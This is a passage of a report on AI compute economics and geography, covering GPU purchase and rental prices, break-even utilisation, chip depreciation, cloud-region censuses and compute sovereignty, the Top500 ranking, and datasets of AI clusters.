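Most chip suppliers don't publish wholesale prices, so the researchers' cost estimates rely on retailers and expert reports, and prices change quickly. Google didn't sell TPUs at the time, so the researchers inferred their price from similar Nvidia chips. Discounts are private and vary widely. Analysts' figures imply that Microsoft paid 33% less than other buyers, and the US government's Summit supercomputer may have got nearly 50% off. If the true discount were zero, an estimate would be 15% too low, and if it were 50%, the estimate would be 70% too high. The published costs available for checking the estimates come mainly from public-sector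 machines, and some include years of running costs.

It can also be unclear what a "chip price" includes. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) gives $25,000 to $40,000 for an H100 and $200,000 to $320,000 for a server with eight of them. The server price is exactly eight times the chip price, with nothing added for the server's other components. If a chip price already includes a share of the server, applying the 1.64 factor would count that share twice.

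For Colossus, the two methods agree well. Its 200,000 chips are rated at 700 watts each. Multiplying their total by 1.82, the factor Epoch AI uses in its data on GPU clusters, gives about 255 megawatts of IT power. At $26 billion per gigawatt, the equipment would cost $6.6 billion. The agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, since two of the chip-count method's main authors work at Epoch AI. Epoch AI's facility figure of $12 billion per gigawatt has better outside support. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield of $11.7 million per megawatt, or $11.7 billion per gigawatt.

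### What H100s rent for

The H100 has the longest price record of the chips now in wide use. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average of prices across cloud companies and marketplaces that gives hyperscalers more weight than smaller providers. The H100 version also includes surveys of contract prices, and SemiAnalysis publishes it with separate ranges for on-demand rental and contracts, each covering the middle half of prices.

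| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | no figure | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

Rents fell for two years and then rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contract prices rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35, and attributes the rise to new demand, including from AI laboratories that had just raised money. On-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who already had some would not give it up. The composite index barely moved in those months despite the shortage.

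Prices vary much more between providers than over time. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) reports that on-demand H100s cost from about $2 to $12 an hour, with most single-GPU offers between $2 and $7. GPUPriceBook's *Cheapest H100 rental in 2026* (2026) found H100s at smaller providers for $1.90 to $2.30 an hour in June, against about $6.88 at Amazon, $10.98 at Google and $12.29 at Microsoft. It explains that the hyperscalers sell whole eight-GPU machines bundled with processors, memory and support.

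Few large customers pay those list prices. Amazon sells prepaid blocks of H100 time at $5.97 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). The guide lists Microsoft's price as $6.98, little more than half of GPUPriceBook's figure, so a price list can be badly wrong about even a single provider.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares advertised rates with what customers paid. In mid-October 2026, an index of transactions at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, 22% below the $3.53 median of 36 advertised rates. Part of the gap may come from differences in which providers the two samples include.

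Leases of whole sites are harder to price. In June 2026, SpaceX was charging Anthropic $1.25 billion a month and reported Anthropic's capacity as about 325,000 GPUs. If both figures cover the same chips, the rent comes to about $5.27 per GPU-hour. That is roughly twice the price of a one-year H100 contract, but the lease covers a mix of older and newer chips, and either side could end it early.

### What B200s rent for

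The B200, the GPU inside the GB200, became much more expensive to rent during 2026. SemiAnalysis' index of its rental price was $3.68 in April. By early December it had reached $6.62, up from $5.52 three months before, according to the Ukrainian news report *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* ("The AI bubble is holding firmly") (Сизов, 2026). A rival index from the data company Ornn rose from $6.38 to $8.92 over the same three months, and is now more than a third higher than SemiAnalysis' for the same chip.

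Contract prices rose less than spot prices, and the longer contracts rose least. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item based on figures from the price tracker Silicon Data, reports that between May and November the spot price of a B200 rose by 28%, 12-month contracts by 22% and 24-month contracts by 14%.

Some sources reported falling prices late in the year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in November. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut the rent on its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11 as Anthropic returned chips. Both link the extra supply at least partly to new US limits on Chinese customers' use of Nvidia chips. Ornn's head of markets told reporters that its data showed only a small, one-off dip in on-demand prices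 after the limits took effect.

### The utilisation at which owning breaks even

Suppose a company can rent B200s by the hour and pay only for the hours it uses. Owning them is cheaper if the share of time they are in use exceeds the owner's hourly cost at full utilisation divided by the hourly rent.

| Rent per B200-hour | Break-even, five-year life | Break-even, three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| $3.68 (SemiAnalysis, April 2026) | 65% | 89% |
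| $6.62 (SemiAnalysis, December 2026) | 36% | 49% |
| $8.92 (Ornn, December 2026) | 27% | 37% |

Owning looks attractive at December's rents, even for a company that leaves its chips idle half the time. In April, a company that expected its chips to last three years would have had to keep them busy almost constantly to break even. Price changes over those eight months moved the break-even point more than assuming a five-year chip life instead of a three-year one would.

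These percentages assume that the rent stays the same for as long as the owner has the chips. This favours ownership, because a company that rents would benefit from any price cut, while an owner has already paid for its chips. The H100 index, which started at the same $6.62 in the second half of 2023, gives a more realistic path for rents. If B200 rents followed it down and then levelled off at $2.82, roughly the H100's level in early 2026, they would average about $4.20 over three years and $3.65 over five. The break-even utilisation would rise to 78% for a three-year life and 66% for five years.

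Utilisation does not affect the comparison with a take-or-pay lease, because the tenant pays for idle hours too. The owner's cost at full utilisation can therefore be compared directly with the contract price. On the same assumptions, an H100 costs its owner about $1.47 an hour over five years or $2.00 over three. One-year contracts cost $2.10 to $2.70 an hour in April 2026, more than owning in either case. Six months earlier they cost $1.45 to $1.95, so renting would have been cheaper for a buyer who expected a three-year life.

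### Published comparisons with renting chips

Zhuang and colleagues work for Winning Health, a Chinese medical software company. They estimate that an A800, a version of Nvidia's older A100 for the Chinese market, costs its owner $0.79 an hour, while large cloud providers charge $2.82 to $5.64 for comparable chips. They spread the chip's price of 120,000 yuan over three years and add electricity and 3% a year for maintenance.

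The gap is so large partly because the $0.79 estimate covers only the GPU, without the server around it, the rack, the network or staff, and assumes 100% utilisation, as the researchers acknowledge. It also excludes finance and building costs. Multiplying the hardware costs by Pilz and colleagues' server and network factors raises the figure to about $1.50, and at 70% utilisation it becomes about $2.15. Owning is still cheaper, but by much less, and a customer with a negotiated discount might be able to rent for $2.15 or less.

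GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, reaches the opposite conclusion. It says renting is more cost-effective for most organisations unless they need more than 10,000 GPU-hours a month for several years, and that buyers may wait six to 12 months for delivery. But just 14 GPUs running continuously provide about 10,000 GPU-hours a month, so by the company's rule, anyone who can keep two eight-GPU servers busy for years should consider buying. The advice suits small firms with occasional needs but is not relevant to the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that large AI developers use.

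Other guides to buying and renting also come from companies with something to sell. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from Spheron, another cloud company, lists card prices of $25,000 to $35,000 and rents of $2.20 to $12.29 an hour. At the lowest rent, the card alone costs as much as 16 to 22 months of constant rental (11,000 to 16,000 hours). At the highest, it costs as much as three to four months, so the choice of rent can determine whether buying or renting looks cheaper.

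### Comparisons with paying by the token

A company that only wants to use a model can instead pay a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI for each token, the fragment of text that models read and write. The price covers the model as well as the chips, and the developer can spread its hardware costs over many customers. Findings about the cost of paying per token do not carry over to renting chips. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026.

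*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied one software developer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese company that makes servers and employs all three authors. The developer spent 28 days using Anthropic's Claude Opus models, paid for by the token, and the next 28 days using GLM, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on four of the company's own Blackwell GPUs.

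In a server maker's study, owning GPUs was cheaper than using Claude only when the GPUs were well used. Owning cost 40.1% less if other staff shared the GPUs and the project paid only for its portion, but 43.8% more if the project had to pay for them full-time.

Claude was also much cheaper than its list price suggests, because a coding agent sends the same files to the model again and again, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for text that it has recently processed. These discounts cut the bill by 88.6%. With the cheaper system, used in the second period, 74.9% of the changes the developer saved were repairs to earlier code, against 45.9% in the first. With one developer and no random assignment, the study cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the different software around it or the different tasks. The study's costs include labour, so the 40.1% saving already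 partly accounts for the extra repairs.

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated how many months of token fees would pay for the hardware to run an open model. Their answers range from 0.3 to 69.3 months. A $2,000 graphics card running a small model pays for itself within about three months. Kimi K2, a very large model, needs 16 A100s, which cost $240,000 in total. That hardware pays for itself in 8.7 months compared with paying Claude 4 Opus's token fees, but takes 69.3 months compared with paying for the much cheaper GPT-5.

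Their cost model counts only GPUs and electricity, and leaves staffing and maintenance to future work. It also assumes two output tokens for every input token. Output tokens cost five to eight times as much as input tokens at the services in the study, so this assumption makes paying by the token look expensive. With the ratio reversed, which is closer to how coding agents work, Kimi K2's break-even time would rise from 69 months to about 120, much longer than the chips are expected to stay competitive.

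### How long AI chips keep their value

The worked example shows why investors argue about chip lifetimes. A chip can still work after five years, but investors disagree about how much it will earn once several newer generations are on the market.

An owner who replaces its equipment after three years has the same yearly cost as one who keeps it for five if the old equipment sells for about 45% of its original price. Assuming a three-year life with no resale value is therefore pessimistic, and the dispute is largely about whether three-year-old equipment is worth closer to half its original price or to nothing.

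The H100's contract prices support the optimists. The middle of the range for one-year contracts fell only 19%, from about $2.98 in the second half of 2023 to $2.40 in April 2026. The composite index of rents fell 58% between 2023 and March 2026, but it gives more weight to hyperscalers' prices, which in 2023 were far above one-year contract prices. Much of the index's fall therefore probably reflects the end of very high list prices. Buyers of large clusters mostly pay contract prices, so the smaller decline is more relevant to them.

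Old chips are also cheap to keep running. Power, repairs and staff for an H100 cost about 31 cents an hour on the worked example's assumptions. Rents could fall almost 90% from October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour before the owner would save money by switching the chip off. By then it would have been a poor investment, but it would still be producing useful compute.

That argument is weaker at a site that has run out of power, where an old chip uses electricity that a new one could use. Going by SemiAnalysis' indexes, in spring 2026 an H100 earned about $2.20 an hour per kilowatt of IT power and a B200 about $1.75, so there was no reason to replace the older chip. By December the B200 earned about $3.15, against about $2.15 for an H100 at October's transaction price. New equipment would cost its owner about 75 cents an hour per kilowatt, most of that $1 difference, so replacement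 was becoming worthwhile but wasn't urgent.

In November 2025, renting a B200 cost only $0.28 an hour more than renting the older H200, but the gap had widened to $1.80 when the venture investor Tunguz wrote about it in a July 2026 blog post. He reads this as a warning that older chips lose value when new models demand newer hardware. But the gap can also widen while both rents rise, and contract prices for the even older H100 went up over part of the same period. An owner with a fixed loan can keep repaying it as long as its own rent holds up, even if newer chips earn more.

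A greater danger to owners is that rents for all chip generations fall together. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news summary, reports that a cloud company recovers its investment in chips in about nine months at December's rents. Epoch AI's equipment cost of $54,000 gives a similar payback period of about eight months, but only if the chip is rented out every hour at Ornn's $8.92. At $6.62 an hour, and with the facility included, payback takes 16 months, not counting running costs. The same summary warns that chipmakers may soon supply more chips than data centres can install, and that Nvidia has offered cloud customers up to $118 billion in guarantees to keep sales going. An owner who bought at the end of 2026 needs rents to stay high for well over a year before the chip's lifespan starts to matter.

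## Cloud region listings and where rented chips are offered

Cloud providers' websites show which types of chip customers can rent in each region. Some regions offer only older GPUs or none at all. Researchers have used these listings to map where rented AI compute is located. The listings are public, so anyone can repeat the method at little cost. However, they don't show how many chips each region has.

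### How a census of cloud regions works

Lehdonvirta and colleagues took the first census in October 2023. They chose six providers that together held most of the market: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They listed every region each provider offered, using the companies' websites and customer interfaces.

For each region, they then recorded which of five Nvidia GPUs a customer could select. The V100 (2017), A100 (2020) and H100 (2023) were Nvidia's flagship chips of successive generations. The other two, the A800 and H800, were versions for China that Nvidia designed to comply with the American export rules of the time.

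The researchers then estimated each region's location by looking up the city in its name in a database of world cities. This is precise enough to identify the region's country, but not a particular building. *Beyond Energy* (2026), which estimates the environmental impact of running AI models in different places, similarly matches regions to cities, using Brussels for Google's "europe-west1", for example. It says these matches are not meant to show where individual data centres are.

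Finally, the researchers added up the regions in each country. A region counted as "GPU-enabled" if it offered at least one of the five chips. The Netherlands, for example, had four regions. Two offered both A100s and V100s, and one of those two also offered H100s. The researchers counted Hong Kong separately from mainland China because its legal system is partly distinct and providers list it on its own.

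### What the 2023 census found

The census found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs.

| Location | All regions | With GPUs | With H100s | With A100s | With V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| Mainland China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| European Union | 29 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Elsewhere | 95 | 43 | 0 | 13 | 38 |

The EU row is the sum of the paper's figures for individual countries. The paper gives a different EU total of 34 regions, 11 of them with GPUs.

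China had the most regions with GPUs, but only a third of them offered A100s, compared with 18 out of 22 in the United States. The only regions that offered H100s were eight in the United States and the one in the Netherlands. None of the six providers offered the A800 or H800 anywhere, including China.

The researchers sorted countries into three groups. The 17 "Compute North" countries, including the United States and China, hosted A100s or H100s, which the researchers considered suitable for training advanced models. In the 13 "Compute South" countries, the best chip on offer was the V100, which is better suited to running finished models. Every other country was in the "Compute Desert", where the six providers offered no GPUs. The names loosely follow the Global North and South, since India is in the Compute North and Switzerland in the Compute South.

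The labels are meant to show what a government could regulate. A Compute North country could require an audit of developers' data and algorithms before training starts in a local region. A Compute South country could control which systems run on its territory but would have less influence over how developers build them. Compute Desert countries depend on data centres under other countries' laws.

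These labels don't account for all the AI compute in a country. Finland, for instance, is in the Compute Desert, although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The boundary between North and South also depends on which chips count as good enough for training, and that changes quickly. If the researchers had required H100s, the Compute North would have included only the United States and the Netherlands.

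### A chip on offer can mean a few or many thousands

A region with a few dozen A100s counts the same as one with tens of thousands, so China's lead of 27 regions to 22 doesn't show which country had more computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues' estimates of cluster sizes put the United States far ahead.

A listing also does not show whether any chips are available. During the shortage of spring 2026, a customer could find a chip in a catalogue and still be unable to rent it.

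Lehdonvirta's team interviewed ten experts about how many GPUs each region has: five researchers, three people from hyperscale cloud providers and two from policy. None was willing or able to give a number or point to a public source for one. Providers treat these numbers as highly confidential. The experts did say that the numbers vary a lot between regions, and that some regions have so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers can use them, or that training a large model there would take too long.

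The ten people the researchers consulted generally agreed that US regions probably have more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. Chinese regions might have large numbers of V100s to make up for the chip's lower speed. The researchers conclude that adding quantities would probably strengthen the patterns they found. That is plausible for the American lead, which Pilz's data also supports. But the conclusion rests on the impressions of ten people from the researchers' own professional networks, some of whom worked for the companies that would not disclose the figures.

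The interviews helped explain why the newest chips were concentrated in so few places. Few cloud customers train very large models, one expert said, so it makes sense to put "a critical mass of compute in some location" and not copy it everywhere. Developers in other countries can send their training work to the United States with little loss of performance. But a finished model, such as one used in a voice assistant, responds more slowly if its server is far away. This would explain why V100s were spread more evenly around the world than A100s. Another expert expected more training capacity in Europe, where some customers have data that they cannot send abroad.

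### Chips that the listings leave out

The 2023 census covered only Nvidia GPUs. Lehdonvirta's team left out chips that cloud companies design themselves, such as Google's TPUs, citing logistical reasons. A region where Google offered only TPUs would therefore have counted as having no AI chips. This is a large gap, because the researchers think TPUs are probably a significant fraction of all AI compute. The omission also affects the count for China, because Huawei rents out its own Ascend chips.

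Counts of cloud regions exclude private clusters, so Colossus 1 would add nothing to the US total, while a small cloud region with a few V100s would add one.

The chips most likely to be missing from Chinese cloud listings are the ones that US rules restrict. One expert argued that if restricted GPUs were reaching China through unofficial imports, they were probably going into private clusters, where they would attract less attention. A public cloud that openly offered them would risk losing access to the chips Nvidia could still legally sell it. TIME's report on the census notes that the absence of H100s from Chinese listings means only that cloud companies say they have none there. The listings are good evidence that Chinese customers could not openly rent H100s from the big providers in 2023, but very weak evidence of how many H100s were in the country.

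### The follow-up and its three levels of sovereignty

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), the same three researchers repeated the exercise with data from the end of 2024. They added three European providers (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud) and asked the broader question of how far a country controls the AI compute on its territory. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the main results.

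| | October 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| All regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| In the United States | 22 | 26 |
| In China | 27 | 22 |
| In the European Union | 9 | 27 |

Of the 33 countries, 24 had chips suitable for training and nine had chips suitable only for inference. Keegan (2025), in *Just 32 countries have an AI data center*, reports the study's total as 32 countries, and Deloitte quotes it as 34.

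The table is not reliable evidence of a trend. The EU gained 18 regions, but up to six may appear only because the researchers added European providers. China lost five regions, although the researchers still covered all three of its providers. In South America, the 2023 census found V100s in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru, while the follow-up found AI chips only in Brazil. Providers may have withdrawn their old V100s, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted.

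Hawkins and colleagues divide "compute sovereignty" into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, where the companies that own the data centres come from, and where the chip vendors come from. A country can do well on one level and badly on another.

At least some AI compute is located in 33 countries, but its ownership is much more concentrated. A New York Times article by Satariano and Mozur, republished by the NZ Herald in 2025, reports that US companies ran 87 of the 132 cloud regions, 63 of them abroad. Chinese companies ran 39, 19 of them abroad, and European companies ran six. By subtraction, American companies ran 24 of the 26 regions in the United States, and Chinese companies ran 20 of the 22 in China. American or Chinese companies ran at least 78 of the 84 regions in the rest of the world.

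If sovereignty requires both local data centres and a domestically owned provider, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify. Smaller local providers outside the census may still contribute meaningfully to their home markets, according to the researchers quoted by ITPro.

Chip vendors are even more concentrated. Keegan reports that the United States and China are the only countries that host chips from domestic suppliers. Keegan also reports that US companies supply 95.5% of the world's AI chips, but that figure is most likely the share of regions that offer American chips, since it matches 126 of the 132 regions and the study did not count chips. Chinese providers also relied on Nvidia outside China, using its chips in 16 of their 19 regions there.

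A government that wants more sovereignty has to decide which level matters most. Hawkins and colleagues argue that attracting foreign data centres makes the supply of computing more secure, but uses local energy, water and land and leaves ownership abroad.

### The OECD's version

The OECD adopted the method in a working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which treats the 2023 census as a pilot. According to the OECD's summary, 13 member countries had compute for rent that was suitable for training, four more had compute suitable only for running models, and the rest had none.

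According to the summary, 101 of the 187 regions were in OECD countries. Only 52 of those 101 had GPUs. The worldwide number of regions with GPUs also happened to be 101, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

According to the OECD, the nine providers receive over 70% of global spending on public cloud services. Coverage may be higher, depending on the definition of the market. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) estimates that the three American companies have roughly 70% of the market for on-demand cloud infrastructure and that the three Chinese ones have much of the rest. But these are shares of spending on all cloud services, and a neocloud such as CoreWeave has a larger share of AI compute than of the general cloud market. The census therefore probably covers less of the AI compute for rent than either figure suggests.

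The OECD has since automated the work with software that queries the providers' systems and records which chips are available in each "availability zone", a subdivision of a region that contains one or more data centres. The data now includes TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which fixes one of the main gaps in the 2023 census. The OECD grades each zone by the best chip it offers. The top grade is for chips that can train models. The V100 is in the middle grade, for chips that can adapt a finished model but are less suitable for training one from scratch.

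The new figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. One region can contain several zones, so a country's total can rise without any new data centres. The list of providers has also changed. It includes Baidu but not yet Huawei, Oracle or CoreWeave. The automated version still has no quantities, because providers do not publish them through these systems either. The OECD advises against treating the results as a definitive measure of a country's success, since some governments may reasonably choose to use compute abroad.

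### Why territory and control can diverge

A census of regions assigns each data centre to the country where it stands. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the nationality of the company matters legally as well. Under international law, a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens within its borders (the territorial principle) and over its own citizens and companies when they act abroad (the nationality principle). An Amazon data centre in Ireland is therefore subject to Irish law, while Amazon is also subject to US law because it is an American company.

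Both the United States and China have used the nationality principle in legislation. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows law enforcement agencies to obtain warrants for data that American companies store anywhere in the world. *Weaponised interdependence* gives Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act as another example, and describes China's National Intelligence Law as thought to have comparable effects. According to *Sovereign Compute*, in the newsletter ciphertalk, Microsoft France confirmed under oath at a French Senate hearing in June 2025 that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France from US authorities, even in a service marketed as sovereign.

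These laws mainly concern access to data, but governments could also use sanctions to stop foreign customers from using chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that both the American and Chinese governments could make their companies refuse service to sanctioned organisations. They illustrate the effects of losing service with an accidental outage at an Amazon data centre in Virginia in December 2021, when banking apps stopped responding and warehouses came to a standstill.

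To estimate how far American jurisdiction might extend, Richardson's team collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, announced up to the third quarter of 2024, and recorded who ran each one. Few projects had published chip counts, so the team used investment value as a rough measure of size. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total value, and 56% of the value of projects with reported AI uses. Confirmed domestic operators had 11% of the total value.

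The researchers combined this with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

On this estimate, the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, through territory or through American operators. The researchers call this a rough initial figure. They could not identify an operator for 36% of the value outside the United States, and if American companies run all of it, the total would rise to about 93%. The true figure could also be below 76%, because public information on Chinese data centres is scarce and American companies probably run few of them. Synergy's 54% refers to hyperscale data centres of all kinds, not to AI chips.

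A legal claim over a data centre also does not guarantee control of it. Richardson and colleagues note that two governments can claim jurisdiction over the same data centre, and that the outcome depends on their power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the countries. The host government can send inspectors to the building or cut off its electricity, while the operator's home government can fine or prosecute the company's executives.

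Richardson's team criticise earlier work, including the 2023 census, for treating a data centre's location as a sign of national control. The criticism is fair for the Compute North and South labels, which depend only on location. But Lehdonvirta and colleagues had already suggested further research on the providers' nationality, and the follow-up measured it.

Some countries appear to consider the owner's nationality when deciding whose data centres to host. *Weaponised interdependence* used the October 2023 census to test what predicts whether a country hosts American or Chinese cloud regions. Countries that import more from either power also host more of its cloud infrastructure. Countries with a history of conflict with that power are much less likely to host it, and lower trade does not fully explain the effect. The researchers think this reflects choices by host governments more than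 pressure from the US or China.

Cloud companies have responded with "sovereign" services that give customers more local control. Amazon is investing almost €8 billion in a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, and Deloitte reports that one goal is for EU citizens to run and govern it. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI policy, surveyed such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that they can increase domestic control over computing and data but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies. Even a locally owned data centre usually depends on American chips. An American company had designed the GPUs in every AI project for which Richardson's team could find information about them.

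## Databases built from public announcements

Private clusters do not appear in lists of cloud regions, but their owners may still announce them. Researchers have collected these announcements into databases, along with news reports, research papers and published rankings. The databases cover both private clusters and clouds, and often include the number of chips. Their main weakness is that they depend on what owners choose to publish.

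### The Top500 ranking

The Top500 is a ranking of the world's fastest computers, published since 1993 and now updated every June and November. It ranks them by their performance on LINPACK, a test in which each computer solves a very large set of linear equations. Until recently, studies of supercomputing trends relied on the Top500 because there was no other large public dataset.

Owners submit their machines to the TOP500 ranking voluntarily, and running the test takes a cluster away from paying work. Cloud companies own many of the largest AI clusters but have little to gain from a place in the ranking. Some announce a new cluster in a blog post instead, often without saying how many others they have. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists the top ten machines in June 2026. Only one, Microsoft's Eagle in seventh place, belonged to a hyperscaler.

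LINPACK also suits scientific work better than AI. It uses 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar LINPACK scores, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast at 8 bits, because it contains H100s and Fugaku has no GPUs.

Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 ranking in 2022, presumably to attract less attention and avoid US sanctions. Their older machines stay in the ranking until faster ones displace them. In June 2025 TOP500 reported that the number of Chinese machines had fallen from 63 to 46 and that none of the 46 were new.

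China returned in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that entered in first place. LineShine uses only general-purpose processors. It came fourth, with less than half the speed of the US government's El Capitan, on a version of the test that allows lower-precision numbers and is closer to AI work. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought the result might reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its position in AI.

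Even so, the number of Chinese machines kept falling. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) lists 30 in June. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports 18 in November, which put China seventh by number of machines, against 163 for the United States. China also had the top-ranked machine, but neither ranking is a good guide to how many AI chips it has.

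The November 2026 edition of the ranking had only 27 new machines, the fewest of any edition. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking up the new hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold that year, so the ranking missed nearly all of the growth.

### How researchers built a dataset of AI clusters

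To include company clusters in their dataset, Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster". They searched January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows and took the first 10 to 30 results for each phrase. Short windows help to stop a few famous machines from filling the results. They also searched country by country for each year.

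The searches produced over 20,000 web pages. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to extract the name of each cluster and the number and type of its chips. After they merged duplicates, about 2,500 candidates remained. They used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find more sources on each one, and then checked the candidates by hand.

They added entries from other sources, including GPU rental marketplaces, Epoch AI's data on AI models and the Top500. The Top500 lists the total number of cores in a machine's accelerators, and dividing that by the cores per chip gives the number of chips. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for clusters in China and Hong Kong.

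To qualify for the dataset, a cluster needed at least 1% of the peak speed of the largest cluster known when it opened, so the threshold rose over time and reached about 2,000 H100e by March 2025. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), which covers the maintained version of the dataset, instead sets a fixed threshold of 1,000 H100e for clusters that opened after 2024. If the 1% rule still applied, Colossus 2 would have raised the threshold to about 11,000 H100e.

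Announcements often need interpretation. Amazon, for example, described one type of cluster as having "more than 4,000" A100s, so the researchers had to choose a number. Sesterce, a French cloud company, announced plans for two data centres with 600 megawatts and 500,000 GPUs between them. That would leave only 1.2 kilowatts for each GPU, but a GB200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power. Epoch AI relied on the power figure and recorded 300,000 GPUs, 150,000 at each site.

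The full dataset had 825 entries, and the researchers left out 355 of them before analysing who owned the clusters and where they were.

| | Entries |
|---|---|
| All entries | 825 |
| Planned, and not yet running in March 2025 | −113 |
| Too small, or outside the definition for another reason | −99 |
| Possible duplicates | −92 |
| Spread over several sites, or possibly so | −36 |
| Too uncertain | −15 |
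| Entries in the analysis | 470 |

The researchers aimed to remove an entry if they saw more than a 25% chance that it duplicated another, so they probably also removed some distinct clusters. When an owner expands a cluster by more than 20% or replaces most of its chips, the dataset gets a new entry, and the old one no longer counts towards the totals.

### What the dataset showed in March 2025

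The peak speed of the leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every nine months. The number of chips per cluster and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so they contributed equally to this growth. These rates come from the 57 clusters that ranked among the ten fastest when they opened.

This is probably the dataset's most reliable result, because companies are keener to publicise their largest machines than their smaller ones. Evidence from AI models supports it. The computing speed needed for the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the speed of the leading company clusters grew by a factor of 3.0, when both are measured in the fastest number format available. The difference is not statistically significant.

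The trend has also held up since. Colossus had 200,000 H100e in March 2025. If the leading cluster grew 2.5 times a year from there, it would reach about 1 million by December 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 1,112,000 for Colossus 2.

The share of computing performance owned by companies rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The largest government machine, El Capitan, had only 22% of the speed of Colossus. Epoch AI gives the shares for May 2025 with 90% confidence intervals:

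| Owner | Share | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 80% | 69–87% |
| Governments and universities | 9% | 5–16% |
| Mixed | 11% | 5–18% |

Pilz and colleagues put the public sector's share at 20% in a workshop version of their paper. That figure probably includes the mixed category, since 9% and 11% add up to 20%.

The United States hosted about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China about 15%. In an update for May 2025, Epoch AI put the United States at 74.5%, China at 14.1%, the European Union at 4.8%, Norway at 1.8% and Japan at 1.4%. These shares are based on where the clusters are, not who owns them.

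China's share appeared to rise to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fall. The researchers don't know whether this change was real or whether they had too little data for those years.

A single cluster can substantially change the national shares. In March 2025, Colossus made up about 16% of the performance in the dataset, slightly more than all known Chinese clusters combined. If China had an unreported cluster of that size, adding it would raise China's share from 15% to about 27% and lower the American share to about 65%.

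### Which chips and companies are missing

The dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of AI compute in early 2025, though coverage varied widely. The researchers reached this figure by comparing their totals with public estimates of how many chips manufacturers had produced and how many each company owned.

| Chips | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| All Nvidia H100s | 20–37% |
| All AMD MI300Xs | 18% |
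| All Nvidia A100s | about 12% |
| All Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips designed for China | about 2% |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| Microsoft's H100s | 14–25% |
| Google's H100s | 5% |
| ByteDance's Nvidia chips of the H100 generation | 3% |
| Apple's H100s | 0% |

Because of these gaps, the researchers did not analyse the shares of individual companies or chip types. A ranking of companies would have put Meta far too high and Google far too low. The dataset is missing nearly all of Google's TPUs and most of its H100s.

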